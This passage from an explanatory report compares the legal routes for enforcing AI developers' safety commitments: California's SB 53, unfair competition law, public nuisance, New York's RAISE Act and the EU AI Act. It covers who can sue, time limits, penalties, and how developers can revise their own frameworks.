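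| SB 53 | The attorney general | Probably one year for penalties | The developer did not follow its framework, or misled people | Amend the framework first |
| Unfair competition | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who lost money or property | Four years | The practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | Make vaguer promises |
| Public nuisance | Public officials, and people with special injuries | Little or none while the danger lasts | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public | Show that the danger is under control |

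California's attorney general is the only plaintiff who can use every legal route, so enforcement depends heavily on one elected official's priorities and staff. Musk had the money and a personal reason to pursue a long lawsuit, but not enough time. Ordinary users can do little about a broken safety promise that has not yet hurt them.

If the time limit for penalties is one year, Bonta has until about early February 2027 to seek a fine over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

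Violations are easiest to prove under SB 53, at least in principle, because the attorney general can compare what a developer did with what it wrote, without having to show that anyone was deceived or harmed. But the developer controls both the text and most of the evidence. It can revise a difficult rule before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, and the law would then require only an explanation. OpenAI has less freedom under its 2025 agreement, which it cannot end without Bonta's consent, but the agreement's most important safety term concerns what directors are thinking, which is harder to prove.

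New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach, but developers will have 72 hours to report incidents rather than California's 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing both states' laws into a federal framework. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 instead lets developers substitute federal rules only for its incident reporting requirements, and only if a state office approves.

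Signing the EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't escape the duty by rewriting its own framework. The Commission can ask whether a developer's precautions were good enough, whereas SB 53 mainly lets California ask whether the developer took the precautions it chose for itself.
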